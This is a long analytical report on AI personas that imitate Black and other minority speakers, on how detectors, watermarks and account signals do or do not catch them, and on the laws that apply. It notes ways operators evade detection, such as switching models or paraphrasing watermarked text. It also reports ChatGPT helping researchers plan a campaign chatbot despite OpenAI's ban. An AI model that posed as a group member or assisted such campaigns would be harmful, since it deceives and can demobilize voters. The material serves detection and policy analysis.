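Critics called the AI character Emma digital blackface within days. In *Emma AI Is Creepy as Hell. People Keep Talking to it Anyway*, Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026) sees Emma as a revival of the Mammy, the stock figure of a Black woman who soothes everyone's troubles and has none of her own. She quotes the cultural critic Rebecca Carroll, who called the wish to simulate an exchange with a Black woman "weird and gross" and added, "Leave us out of it."

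Jalloh treats consent and payment as settled and asks who took part when the company decided that the face should be Black. She argues that outsiders cannot inspect a company's hiring, so they will take its silence as an answer. She adds that a licence covers what the actress agreed to now, and that nobody knows what the face will be used to sell in two years or who will own it.

The label fits an older case more clearly than it fits Emma. The training company Mursion had white actors voice avatars of colour, which the scholar Apryl Williams called "just blackface", according to Black Enterprise. Emma has a Black woman's face and voice, and a model supplies the words. The character hardly qualifies under the narrow meaning of the term, non-Black people presenting themselves as Black. Alemoru's broader meaning may include Emma, depending on who runs the company and made the choice, but it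 might also include any advertisement with a Black actor.

Goffney has less control over Emma than an actor has over an appearance in an advertisement. The actor knows the script and can turn down the next one, but Goffney will never hear the conversations that strangers have with her likeness, and they can say what they like to it. This objection would apply to an actor of any race, but it is stronger for a Black woman because of the history that Courquet-Lesaulnier describes, in which Black women had to be patient with whoever was talking to them.

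### What defenders can reply

One defence of these characters is that they increase the representation of Black people in AI. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz found that people tend to picture AI as white, and that tendency will strengthen if companies avoid Black avatars for fear of criticism. Black performers would also lose work. Goffney says she would consider doing more of this work.

This reply works better against some critics than others. Jalloh's complaint is about who makes the decisions, and a company could meet it by hiring Black designers and saying so. No improvement to the character would satisfy Attiah. When NPR asked whether she would want such personas to be diverse, she said "I would prefer humans", and she doubted that the answer was to employ more Black creators to make better Black bots.

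Defenders can also point to demand, since Nuance Labs counted more than a million conversations in the first two weeks. But that figure combines Emma with a second avatar, Nora, so it cannot show that anyone wanted to talk to a Black woman in particular. Some of the interest was curiosity. One user asked Emma to sing a verse by Lil Jon, and another had it say the letter A a hundred times until its voice broke down. Meta's characters were in even less demand, and many had faded from view for lack of users before the scandal briefly drew attention to them. Courquet-Lesaulnier does not dispute that people want Emma, but she objects to what they want it for.

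The best reply is that these are characters, and writers have always invented people unlike themselves. Attiah's answer is that a character needs a consistent core, whereas Liv turned into whatever might keep the user talking. That is a fair criticism of Liv, but it cannot be the whole objection, because Emma is consistent by design and drew the same charge. A better answer is that a novel has its author's name on the cover, so readers know whose idea of a Black woman they are getting and can judge it accordingly, whereas Liv's users were given a fictional author.

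### Aisha

Another approach begins with what the model learns from. In *Off Script* (Taylor, 2026), a comic about Liv, the software designer Jacky Alcine compares AI to lasagne, which is ruined if the early ingredients are wrong. Aisha, a chatbot from the organisation Onyx Impact, follows that logic. In *Aisha*, Diallo (2026) describes it as a system that puts Black identity at the forefront and draws on Black sources to counter the biases of other models.

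An AI character can truthfully be described as having learned from Black writers, though not as being Black, and outsiders can check its sources if the developer publishes the list. Diallo describes Aisha's answers as accurate. To find out whether the sources improve the answers, and by how much, people who know the subjects could compare them with an ordinary chatbot's answers to the same questions.

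Aisha's name may still lead some users to imagine a Black woman, so the approach does not entirely remove the implication that the chatbot belongs to the group. But it does separate sharing what Black writers know from imitating how people talk, which Liv's profile combined. A chatbot can share that knowledge without the imitation because much Black journalism and scholarship is in Standard American English.

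## Telling imitated speech from real speech

Liv and Emma were labelled, but someone who reads fluent AAE or Spanglish from an unlabelled account in a neighbourhood group can judge only by the writing and the account's behaviour. A moderator could count the dialect features in the writing, run it through a general AI-text detector, or check whether the account behaves like part of a network.

### Finding the features

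Software can now find dialect features fairly well. Besides having models continue conversations, De Timmerman and colleagues had them look for five features of AAE grammar in the five real turns of each of 100 interview excerpts. A linguist had marked the same features by hand. For each excerpt and feature, a model answered five times whether the feature was present, and the majority answer counted.

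The researchers scored the answers with *F1*, which combines *precision*, the share of a program's "yes" answers that are right, and *recall*, the share of true cases it finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. A program that never reports a rare feature scores 0 for that feature, even if its accuracy is high. *Macro* F1 averages the F1 scores for the five features, so a rare feature counts as much as a common one.

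| Program | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Classifier trained on CORAAL interviews | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The models without reasoning mostly erred by reporting features that weren't there. When they reported a missing *-s* on a verb, they were wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

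The top score is probably slightly too high. For these results, the models wrote their own instructions after the researchers told them that their earlier answers contained too many false positives. That hint came from the same 100 excerpts used for scoring, so Gemini's 0.84 with ready-made instructions may be the fairer figure. A single linguist marked the excerpts, and no AAE speaker was available to check the marks.

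Even a perfect score on this test would not show who wrote a text, because every excerpt was real speech. *He be walking to school* contains habitual *be* whether a person or a model wrote it. Feature counts are evidence about the author only if people and models use the features at different rates.

### What a missing double negative is worth

In Dunlap and McCoy's interviews, real speakers used negative concord (*I don't never have no problems*) in 5.15% of sentences, while GPT-4o mini used it in 0.23%. A text without any negative concord is therefore more typical of the model than of a real speaker.

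If a feature appears in each sentence independently with probability *r*, the chance that it appears in none of *n* sentences is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| | 20 sentences | 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a real speaker uses none | 34.7% | 0.5% |
| Chance that GPT-4o mini uses none | 95.6% | 79.8% |
| Ratio in favour of the machine | 2.8 to 1 | 158 to 1 |
| Probability of a machine, starting from 1% | 2.7% | 61% |

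The last row depends on how common machines are in the group. If 1% of the accounts are machines, the odds that any one account is a machine are 1 to 99 before anyone reads its text. Multiplying those odds by 2.8 gives 2.8 to 99, a probability of 2.7%, and multiplying them by 158 gives 158 to 99, or 61%.

A moderator can learn almost nothing from twenty sentences, and even a hundred leave a 39% chance that the suspect is a real member. In a forum where programs run half the accounts, the same twenty sentences would give a 73% chance that the suspect is a program. A hundred sentences can also be hard to collect. Comments in Operation High Five rarely ran past ten words, so an account would have had to post about a hundred of them.

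### What breaks the calculation

The calculation wrongly treats sentences as independent. People slip into dialect for a story or a joke and then out again, and the models' AAE also came in bursts, so repeated evidence from the same burst should count for less. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) uses a correction for correlated words under which 100 items with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbours carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. If sentences behaved that way, the ratio of 158 would fall to about 15.

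Speakers also differ. In De Timmerman and colleagues' sample, 37 of the 100 real excerpts contained none of the five features, and at least 88 contained no negative concord. If one real member in five never uses negative concord and the others use it slightly more, keeping the average at 5.15%, a randomly chosen real member has about a 20% chance of using none in 100 sentences, compared with 0.5% in the simple calculation. The ratio then falls to 4.

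Language models' rates of negative concord also vary by genre and by model. In Dunlap and McCoy's study, GPT-4o mini's rate was 0.23% in life stories but 2.05% in tweets, close to the 2.50% in real tweets. Llama 3's tweets had a rate of 2.67%, so the absence of negative concord in tweets is slight evidence that a person wrote them rather than Llama 3.

| Assumption, for 100 sentences with no negative concord | Ratio in favour of the machine | Probability of a machine, starting from 1% |
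|---|---|---|
| Simple calculation | 158 | 61% |
| Neighbouring sentences correlate | 15 | 13% |
| One speaker in five never uses the feature | 4 | 4% |
| Tweets by GPT-4o mini | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| Tweets by Llama 3 | 0.8 | 0.8% |

A moderator could look for overuse instead. Llama 3 put *ain't* in 8.8% of its tweet sentences and real people in 2.4%, so on the same simple assumptions, Llama would be about 230 times as likely as a real person to use it nine times in 100 sentences. But this test would wrongly flag people who speak the strongest dialect, while the test for missing features would wrongly flag members who write mostly in Standard American English. If the moderator ran both tests, only average speakers would be safe from being flagged. An operator who knew about the tests could also tell the model to use dialect features at the average rate.

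Overuse of dialect markers may be a more useful cue for human readers. *DiaLLM* (2026) describes a model that learned to use as many dialect markers as it could in its English, most of them Indian English. Annotators thought its output was less dialectal than more natural text with more contractions. But overuse can also mislead readers. The Black readers in Sandoval and colleagues' survey saw more African American English in the models' exaggerated passages than in real speech.

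### General detectors and short text

General detectors ignore dialect and look for signs that a model wrote the text. Many use *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Detectors calculate it by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives each word, based on the words before it. Models tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests a machine. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, measured an average of 2.1 for Czech text by GPT-4o and 3.3 for the published human writing that it imitated. But real thesis abstracts scored 2.3, so formulaic human writing can look much like a machine's.

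Other detectors learn from labelled examples of human and machine text. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that they largely pick up the same signal, how typical a text is, whereas Al Ali and colleagues conclude that current detectors work without relying on perplexity.

Short text is a problem for both kinds, because a detector's score is roughly an average over *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and averages over few tokens vary more. Janga and Zhan work out what this does to a fixed threshold. If a threshold flags a share α of human texts of length *n*₀, then at length *n* it flags

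1 − Φ(*z*√(*n*/*n*₀)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to α (1.64 for 5%). A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts at 200 tokens should flag 36% at 10 tokens. For Binoculars, a detector that compares the perplexity of a text under two models, the measured figure was 29.4%.

Setting a separate threshold for each text length brings false positives back to 5%, but the detector then misses much of the machine text. Binoculars caught 13% of it at 20 tokens and 59% at 200. A 20-token comment is about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged if a machine wrote it than if a person did, so a flag is about as informative as twenty sentences without negative concord. Janga and Zhan's program reports "insufficient evidence" at lengths where it catches too little machine text. When they required it to catch 80%, it gave no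 verdict at any length they tested.

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a fake community member in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*. They took real users of Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages, had a model describe each user from old conversations, and then had models write what that person would say in a given thread. In one version, the models also saw the user's replies in five similar threads. The messages averaged about 150 characters.

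The *AUC* is the chance that a detector scores a random machine message higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Off-the-shelf detectors such as Binoculars scored 0.65 to 0.68. Detectors that the team trained on these imitations reached 0.97, but only about 0.72 on messages from real AI-run bots on Twitter. Those bots were probably easier to detect than average, because an earlier study had found them through messages that revealed they were AI-run.

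Detectors can also fail on text from models newer than those they were trained on. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, trained detectors on scientific abstracts rewritten by 23 model versions. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions usually worked on the next one. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of human abstracts, they caught 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. An operator could evade such a detector for a while by switching to a newer model.

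The best commercial detectors wrongly flag human writing much less often. Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts in the same study, though it also missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a newer version flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages used as a human control group and caught 71% of machine text in languages other than English. These results come from abstracts and web pages of up to 750 words, so they are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work on a ten-word comment in Taglish.

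### Who gets flagged by mistake

The best-known evidence that detectors treat some writers unfairly comes from Weixin Liang and colleagues, who in 2023 ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by Chinese students. Al Ali and colleagues report that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of these essays as AI-written, but only 5.1% of essays by American eighth-graders. The Chinese students' smaller vocabulary made their English more predictable, which detectors treat as a sign of AI writing. When Liang's team had ChatGPT enrich the essays' word choice, the rate fell to 11.6%, according to *Who Wrote This?* (2026).

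Later studies found a less uniform bias. For *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (2025), Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students. Most detectors flagged English learners more often, but the effect was usually small. Seven detectors flagged non-White learners significantly more often than other students, and only one did so for White learners. But the sample had almost eight times as many non-White learners as White learners, so a difference of the same size would more easily reach significance for non-White learners.

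In Czech, Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against learners, whose essays were less predictable than those of native speakers. A small vocabulary lowers perplexity, while grammatical mistakes raise it. The mistakes apparently matter more in Czech because it has many word endings. Results can depend more on the detector than on the writer. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. Binoculars flagged almost none of them, and one simple perplexity-type detector flagged all of them.

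The most direct evidence on AAE comes from *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025), which tested four open detectors on human-written AAE tweets and human-written Standard American English. The table gives the share of texts that each detector recognised as human.

| Detector | AAE | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 20% | 35% |
| E5 | 71% | 97% |
| Radar | 52% | 72% |
| ZipPy | 98% | 99% |

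E5 wrongly flagged 29% of the AAE tweets and 3% of the standard texts. A forum that used it to remove bots would remove real AAE speakers about ten times as often as other members.

The size of these gaps is uncertain. The texts come from two separate collections, and Basu and colleagues define their measures loosely. They report precision as well as recall for a test they describe as using only human texts, where precision would be uninformative. Desklib also failed on most of the standard texts, which suggests that short, informal writing was a large part of the problem. Basu and colleagues had models write AAE versions of the tweets too, but left those out of the evaluation, so the study does not show whether the detectors would catch imitated AAE.

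Detectors that rely on perplexity should, if anything, be less likely to flag AAE as machine-written. A model trained mostly on standard English gives habitual *be* a low probability, and these detectors treat improbable text as human. ZipPy, which uses how well a text compresses as a stand-in for perplexity, showed almost no gap, though it called nearly every short text human. The three detectors with large gaps were all trained on examples that probably included little AAE. The perplexity effect would also help explain why most of the detectors Stowe and colleagues tested flagged Black students' essays less often than other students', but students may use little AAE in school essays.

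A community could reduce the risk of flagging its real members by calibrating a detector on its own writing. Janga and Zhan rank each new text among human texts of similar length and flag it only if it scores among the most machine-like 5%. If the human texts are the group's own posts from before ChatGPT, the detector should flag about 5% of real members' posts, whatever the group's dialect, as long as the group still writes as it did then. A comparison set that mixes different kinds of writing doesn't ensure that rate for each kind. With a mixed set, a perplexity-type detector flagged 13.2% of human Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of human news passages at 50 tokens, though it flagged about 5% overall.

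People are as uneven as software at detecting machine-written text. Three expert annotators in a study by Stowe and colleagues did no better than chance on school essays. But *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) summarizes work by Russell and colleagues in which five people who used language models every day made one mistake on 300 articles. A moderator who knows both the dialect and the patterns in current models' writing might do well on a long post, but nobody seems to have tested this.

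### What a verdict is about

Correctly detecting AI use may not tell a moderator whether a writer belongs to the community. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), two commercial detectors checked human abstracts that a model had lightly edited. Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of them, and GPTZero flagged between 38% and 49%. Those flags are correct in the sense that AI had worked on the text. But people can use AI to edit their posts and still be members of the community, as when a bilingual woman asks ChatGPT to tidy her post about a school closure.

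Human-written text can also be part of a deception. The researchers who unknowingly worked for the Russian campaign Dark Clark wrote much of their own material, so a perfect detector of machine text would have passed it, even though the campaign was deceptive about who was paying.

### Watermarks and provenance labels

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that the company running a model adds to text as the model writes it. In the common "green list" design, a secret key and the preceding text determine which words are green and which are red at each step, and the model favors the green ones. A person who doesn't know the key uses green words only as often as chance predicts, so the company can test a text by counting its green words.

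This is the fairest method for dialect speakers. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) explains that the test compares a text with what would be expected by chance, rather than with normal human writing, so an unusual style does not raise the risk of a false positive.

Detecting a watermark still requires enough text. Suppose that half of all words are "green", that a watermarked model picks green words 75% of the time, and that the company accepts one false alarm per 1,000 human-written comments. A person would write ten green words in a row by chance once in 1,024 tries, so a ten-word comment counts as machine-made only if every word is green. Only 5.6% of the watermarked model's ten-word comments would pass this test. At 200 words, the threshold is about 123 green words and the model averages 150, so the test almost never misses watermarked text.

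An operator can evade watermark detection even in long texts. Nobody can make operators watermark the output of an open-weight model they run on their own machines, and rewriting watermarked text with a second model scrambles the pattern.

*Provenance labels* attach a signed record of origin to a file. They work better for photographs and videos than for writing, because pasting a sentence into a comment box copies only the words. A label on text therefore has to come from the platform that displays it, and the platform must first determine that a machine is posting.

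### Account behaviour

Platforms can often tell imitated speech from real speech by how an account behaves. Trokhymovych and colleagues list the traditional signs of a social bot as a high posting rate, regular activity and unusual patterns of connection to other accounts.

Timing is the easiest sign to fake. A program that replies within seconds at all hours looks nothing like a person with a job, but its operator can delay its replies, as the Zurich team did on Reddit, and stop it from posting overnight.

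Investigators used to expose networks that posted one text from many accounts by finding the duplicated comments. A language model can write a new comment for each account, so the remaining evidence is which posts the accounts comment on. Suppose a news page publishes 1,000 posts a year and two strangers each comment on ten of them at random. They will have 0.1 posts in common on average, so two accounts with eight in common are probably connected. The overlap may still be innocent, since popular posts attract many people and friends follow the same stories. A better baseline than chance is the overlap between ordinary fans of the page.

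Shared infrastructure, such as a common internet address, device or phone number, is harder to disguise than writing style because separate addresses, devices and phone numbers cost money. It can also disprove a claimed identity, which analysis of the writing cannot. Trolling Stone, for instance, used Argentinian Spanish, but its pages had administrators abroad.

These signs do not depend on how people write, so they do not single out dialect speakers. But they wrongly flag other people, such as families who share an internet connection or campaigners who openly post the same appeal. They also miss a patient operator with a single account, or a fraudster who moves victims to a private chat. Trokhymovych and colleagues consider them ineffective against sophisticated AI-run bots, and note that platforms are making it harder for outside researchers to get the data.

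Account signals and text detectors might work better together. A ten-word comment is too short to judge, but if a platform finds 20 such comments from accounts that share a device, it has 200 words that probably came from one source. Nobody has shown that Binoculars does as well on 20 separate comments as on one 200-word passage. Trokhymovych and colleagues do something similar for a single account, averaging the scores of all its messages because they want to identify the user rather than the individual post.

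## Laws and company rules on machines that speak as group members

A moderator who has established that a machine runs an account still needs a rule that the account has broken. An unlabelled machine-run account on a neighbourhood page might, for example, write in AAE as a Black resident and tell readers not to bother voting. As of December 2026, whether this is illegal depends on the country, on exactly what the account tells people about voting, and sometimes on whether a person posted the message. Hardly any law applies to an assistant that everybody knows is a program and that answers a user in AAE because she asked it to.

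### The European duty to disclose

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains rules that have applied since 2 August 2026. A company that provides a chatbot must make sure people learn they are dealing with AI from the start of the first interaction, unless that is obvious. It must also put a machine-readable mark on the text, sound, images and video its system generates. Systems already on sale in August had until 2 December to add the mark. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

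The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July to simplify the rules, amended the Act but kept the August start date. It added the extra months for older systems to comply with the marking duty and postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, but the substance of the transparency duties did not change.

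The EU AI Act applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output, so it could cover a foreign company's bot that poses as a neighbour in Rotterdam and posts in Straattaal. The duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine covers systems built for two-way exchange. It would apply to a bot that argues with its neighbours, but might not apply to one that only posts single comments in a thread.

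A second duty requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters such as politics. They don't have to label it if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, or if an editor takes responsibility for it. A campaign could claim this exemption by paying someone to read and approve each comment, much as the Zurich researchers checked every reply before it went on Reddit. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist could run the Rotterdam neighbour without breaking the law.

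The rules for images, sound and video are stricter. Anyone who uses AI professionally must visibly label a *deepfake*, and the Commission's definition includes invented people who could plausibly exist. A business that made the fake videos of Black women selling their food benefits would have to show a label at the start of each video. The same confession written as a forum post would need a label only if the post counted as informing the public.

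All these duties concern only whether a machine produced something, so an account clearly labelled "AI" complies with Article 50 even if it writes "as a Surinamese mother."

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 goes further. It bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

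1. Somebody sells, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The Rotterdam neighbour meets the first two conditions. The guidelines describe deception as presenting false or misleading information to influence people, and one of their examples is a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative in a scam. The third condition is harder to show, because a regulator has to ask how the average member of the targeted group, here residents who speak Straattaal, would react. Nobody has measured whether such a voice changes what its listeners do, and the experiments with chatbots that matched their users' speech found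 no gain in reliance or persuasion. The guidelines do not require proof that anyone's behaviour changed, but they do require signs that it was likely to.

The case would probably fail the fourth condition. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and a person who stays home on election day does not obviously suffer any of these. The guidelines mention wider harm to society only as something that can compound the others. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* makes a similar point about political targeting based on personal data, which could have a significant effect on citizens without causing them significant harm. If the neighbour invented an emergency fund for the street and collected deposits, the financial harm would be clear.

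A companion ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities covers those due to age, disability or social or economic situation, but not ethnicity or language. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that poverty often overlaps with belonging to a minority, so a campaign aimed at a poor immigrant district might still fall under the ban because the district is poor.

Unlike most other rules, Article 5 may ban a deceptive system even if it carries a notice. The Commission's guidelines allow for this because people who know about an influence cannot always resist it. In a small-scale example, dialect swayed Soukup's students even though they knew that the speakers had chosen it. However, the guidelines also tell authorities to read the bans narrowly, so a labelled machine that claims to be a neighbour is unlikely to be the first case.

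### California's bot law

Since 2019, Section 17941 of California's Business and Professions Code has made it illegal to use an undisclosed bot online "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity". The law applies only if the operator also means to deceive the person about the content of the message in order to sell something or "to influence a vote in an election".

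The legislature seems to have had cases like the fake neighbour in mind, but a prosecutor would have to prove several things. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts are almost entirely "not the result of a person", so an operator who has ChatGPT write comments and pastes them in by hand may not be using one. The people behind Operation High Five may have worked that way. The content must also deceive. A false closing time for the polls would qualify, but "Neither party has done a thing for this street" is an opinion, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the invented resident who holds it is part of the content. That argument is easier if the bot writes "as a Black woman, I" than if it only writes in AAE, because using a dialect is not a statement that can be false.

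An operator who discloses the bot is not liable under the section, whatever else the bot claims about itself.

In 2025 California Assembly member Lori Wilson proposed a bill to widen the law. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025), kept the existing offence and added duties for anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously. It passed the Assembly by 77 votes to 2, but a Senate committee held it back that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

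### Companions and advertisements

American states have since written most of their chatbot laws for *companion chatbots*, programs that keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires an operator to tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to the law firm Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). New York has required regular reminders since November 2025, and Washington's disclosure law starts in January 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states with such laws by mid-2026.

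Legislators wrote these laws mainly out of concern about self-harm, dependence and children, and they still focus on those issues. In September 2026 California's governor signed further bills that limit children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Meta's Liv, whose profile carried an AI label, would probably have met the basic duty in all of these states despite its invented family.

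New York also regulates *synthetic performers*, computer-made figures in advertisements that seem to be human performers. Tech Counsel Tracker's *AI State Legislation* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 11 December 2025 and that it requires advertisers to disclose such figures clearly. It took effect in June 2026. The definition covers figures that viewers would not recognise as any particular real performer, which fits Liv better than Emma, whose face belongs to Courtney Goffney. The law exempts audio advertisements, so a radio spot in which an invented Black grandmother recommends a loan needs no disclosure, although an in-group identity seems to work best through voice.

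### Impersonation fraud

Since April 2024, a rule of the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has forbidden anyone to "falsely pose as" a government agency or a business, "directly or by implication". The rule counts non-profit organisations as businesses, so a bot that claimed to write for the local branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, could break it if the bot were raising money. The scammers in "False Witness", who showed victims a forged bar association card, probably broke the rule because it also covers false claims of affiliation.

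The FTC's impersonation rule covers posing as a government agency or a business, so it does not apply to a chatbot that poses as a Black neighbour. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, including fictitious ones. The extended rule would still apply only to commerce, so it would cover a chatbot that poses as a neighbour to sell a loan but not one that does so to discourage voting.

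The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews comes closest to forbidding invented group members. Since October 2024 it has barred businesses from writing or buying reviews by customers who do not exist. A hair-care company would break the rule if it had a model write "as a Black woman with 4C hair, I finally found my shampoo", because no such customer exists. Labeling the company's own account "AI" would not make the review legal if it was still presented as a customer's.

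### Deceiving voters

American voting law mostly judges a message by its effect on the voter. Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act forbids anyone to "intimidate, threaten, or coerce" a person for voting or trying to vote. In August 2020 two political operatives, Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl, sent a recorded call to about 85,000 numbers, many in Black neighbourhoods. In it, "Tamika Taylor" of a supposed civil rights group told people that police would use postal voting records to find those with old warrants, and warned them not to be "finessed" into giving information "to the man". In 2023 a federal judge in New York ruled that the call broke the Voting Rights Act and the Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871.

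The operatives did not use a language model, but their call had all the features of the fake neighbour, including a Black name and a few words of in-group slang. The call was illegal because of its threat about warrants, so the judge did not need to decide whether pretending to be Tamika Taylor was itself unlawful.

False instructions on how to vote are a different offence, and prosecutors have had less success with it. In 2016 Douglass Mackey posted images on Twitter that told Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. One showed a Black woman in front of an "African Americans for Hillary" sign, and another was in Spanish. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring to deprive people of their rights. An appeals court overturned the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he agreed with anyone else to do it. One person with a language model can run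 this kind of campaign alone, so a conspiracy law is poorly suited to it. Some state laws don't require proof of an agreement. Virginia, for example, forbids knowingly giving voters false information about the time or place of an election to keep them from voting.

Some fake group members neither threaten nor misinform their audience. In October 2016, Woke Blacks, an Instagram account run by the Russian Internet Research Agency, told its followers that they would be better off not voting at all. Real Black voters are free to say the same, and many have. US prosecutors charged the agency's staff with conspiracy to defraud the United States, a charge that relied on the staff being foreigners and hiding this from the government. A domestic campaign that spread the same opinion through invented Black neighbours would be much harder to charge.

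### A label cures most violations

| Rule | How a fake neighbour could break it | Would a clear "AI" label make the conduct lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Chat with people without revealing the machine | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Deceive people in a way likely to do them significant harm | Not always |
| California bot law | Hide the bot and deceive people to make a sale or sway a vote | Yes |
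| New York law on synthetic performers | Appear in a video advertisement | Yes |
| FTC impersonation rule | Pose as an agency, business or charity for gain | Not if it still claimed to represent one |
| FTC rule on fake reviews | Praise a product as an invented customer | Not if the customer still seemed real |
| Voting Rights Act, section 11(b) | Threaten people over voting | No |

An assistant that answers in African American English on request breaks none of these rules, as long as its provider tells users that it is a machine.

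No rule in the table forbids a machine to say that it is Black, but a few newer laws forbid it to claim a profession. Since July 2026, Tennessee has barred AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, Orrick reports. A California law in force since January 2026, which the California Assembly lists as a bill on "deceptive terms or letters", also bars AI products from implying that a licensed person is giving the care. These laws apply even to a chatbot that discloses that it is a program, because a user could know this and still believe that a clinic is responsible for the advice. Grandpa Brian's invented retirees raised the same problem.

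Legislators could copy this approach for ethnic and religious groups. A court could find a language model's claim to be a Black woman false without ruling on who is Black, because no definition of a Black woman includes a language model. This matters because nobody keeps a register of who is Black, as states do of therapists, and few people would want a court to decide the question.

### What developers and platforms forbid

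Company rules already cover some of what the statutes miss, at least on paper. OpenAI's policy, updated on 15 January 2024 before that year's US election, barred people from using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, including through chatbots, and from impersonating individuals or organisations without permission. Later that month OpenAI banned a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

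The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA, 2024) tested how well the company enforced the policy in relation to Latino voters. Its researchers put four requests to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4. They said they were running a political campaign and wanted help creating a chatbot, then asked how to build it in ChatGPT, how to make it interact in Spanish, and how to target it at Latino voters in the United States. ChatGPT helped with all four requests. Its answer to the last one had seven steps, including localised language and "culturally relevant engagement". The researchers ran the test in January and again in April, with the same result both times (Latin Times, 2024).

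In DDIA's test, ChatGPT gave full instructions for a campaign chatbot in English before anyone mentioned Spanish or Latinos. OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots therefore seems to have gone unenforced for everybody, and the test doesn't support DDIA's conclusion that the safeguards put English-language risks first. The researchers never asked for a bot that would pretend to be Latino, and ChatGPT advised them to be open about the bot being automated, so the test doesn't show how the model would have answered a request for a bot with a false identity.

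The models and the policy have changed since. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 still banned political campaigning, as well as election interference, impersonation and "demobilization activities", a term that describes almost exactly what the fake neighbour was meant to do. Anthropic's policy forbids customers to use its models to convince people that they are talking to a human when they are not. A researcher could repeat DDIA's four requests on current models in an afternoon, adding a fifth that asks for an invented Latino identity and an English-speaking audience for comparison.

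Companies enforce these rules mostly by finding and banning accounts, as OpenAI did with High Five and Dark Clark. A ban can stop an operator only if the operator uses the company's service, and it usually comes after the comments have gone up.

Platforms have an advantage here because they can ban a false identity whether a person or a program writes the words. Meta's rules against inauthentic behaviour target networks of accounts that mislead people about who is behind them, whether paid staff or a program runs them. The subreddit r/ChangeMyView banned undisclosed bots. But a platform's rules bind only its users. Meta was free to launch Liv, an AI character presented as a Black mother, on Instagram, although its policy would have led it to remove a similar invented persona created by a user.

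### What Black Americans asked for

Most of these rules aim to protect people from dialect they did not ask for. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans when they would want a model to use AAE. The seven situations included assistants for work and for personal tasks, a customer service bot that opens in AAE, automatic completion of emails and text messages, and a teaching avatar. For each one, people chose one of five answers: always Standard American English, always AAE, a setting the user can switch, automatic detection of how the user is writing, or no preference as long as the system works.

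Most answers were either standard English or the switch. People favoured standard English for email and other more formal settings, and were more open to AAE in casual ones. Automatic detection was more popular for text messages than elsewhere. That makes sense, because a program that completes a text message writes to the user's friends in her name, and turning *tryna* into *trying to* changes how she sounds. By contrast, a customer service bot that switches into AAE after reading two sentences reveals what it has inferred about the customer.

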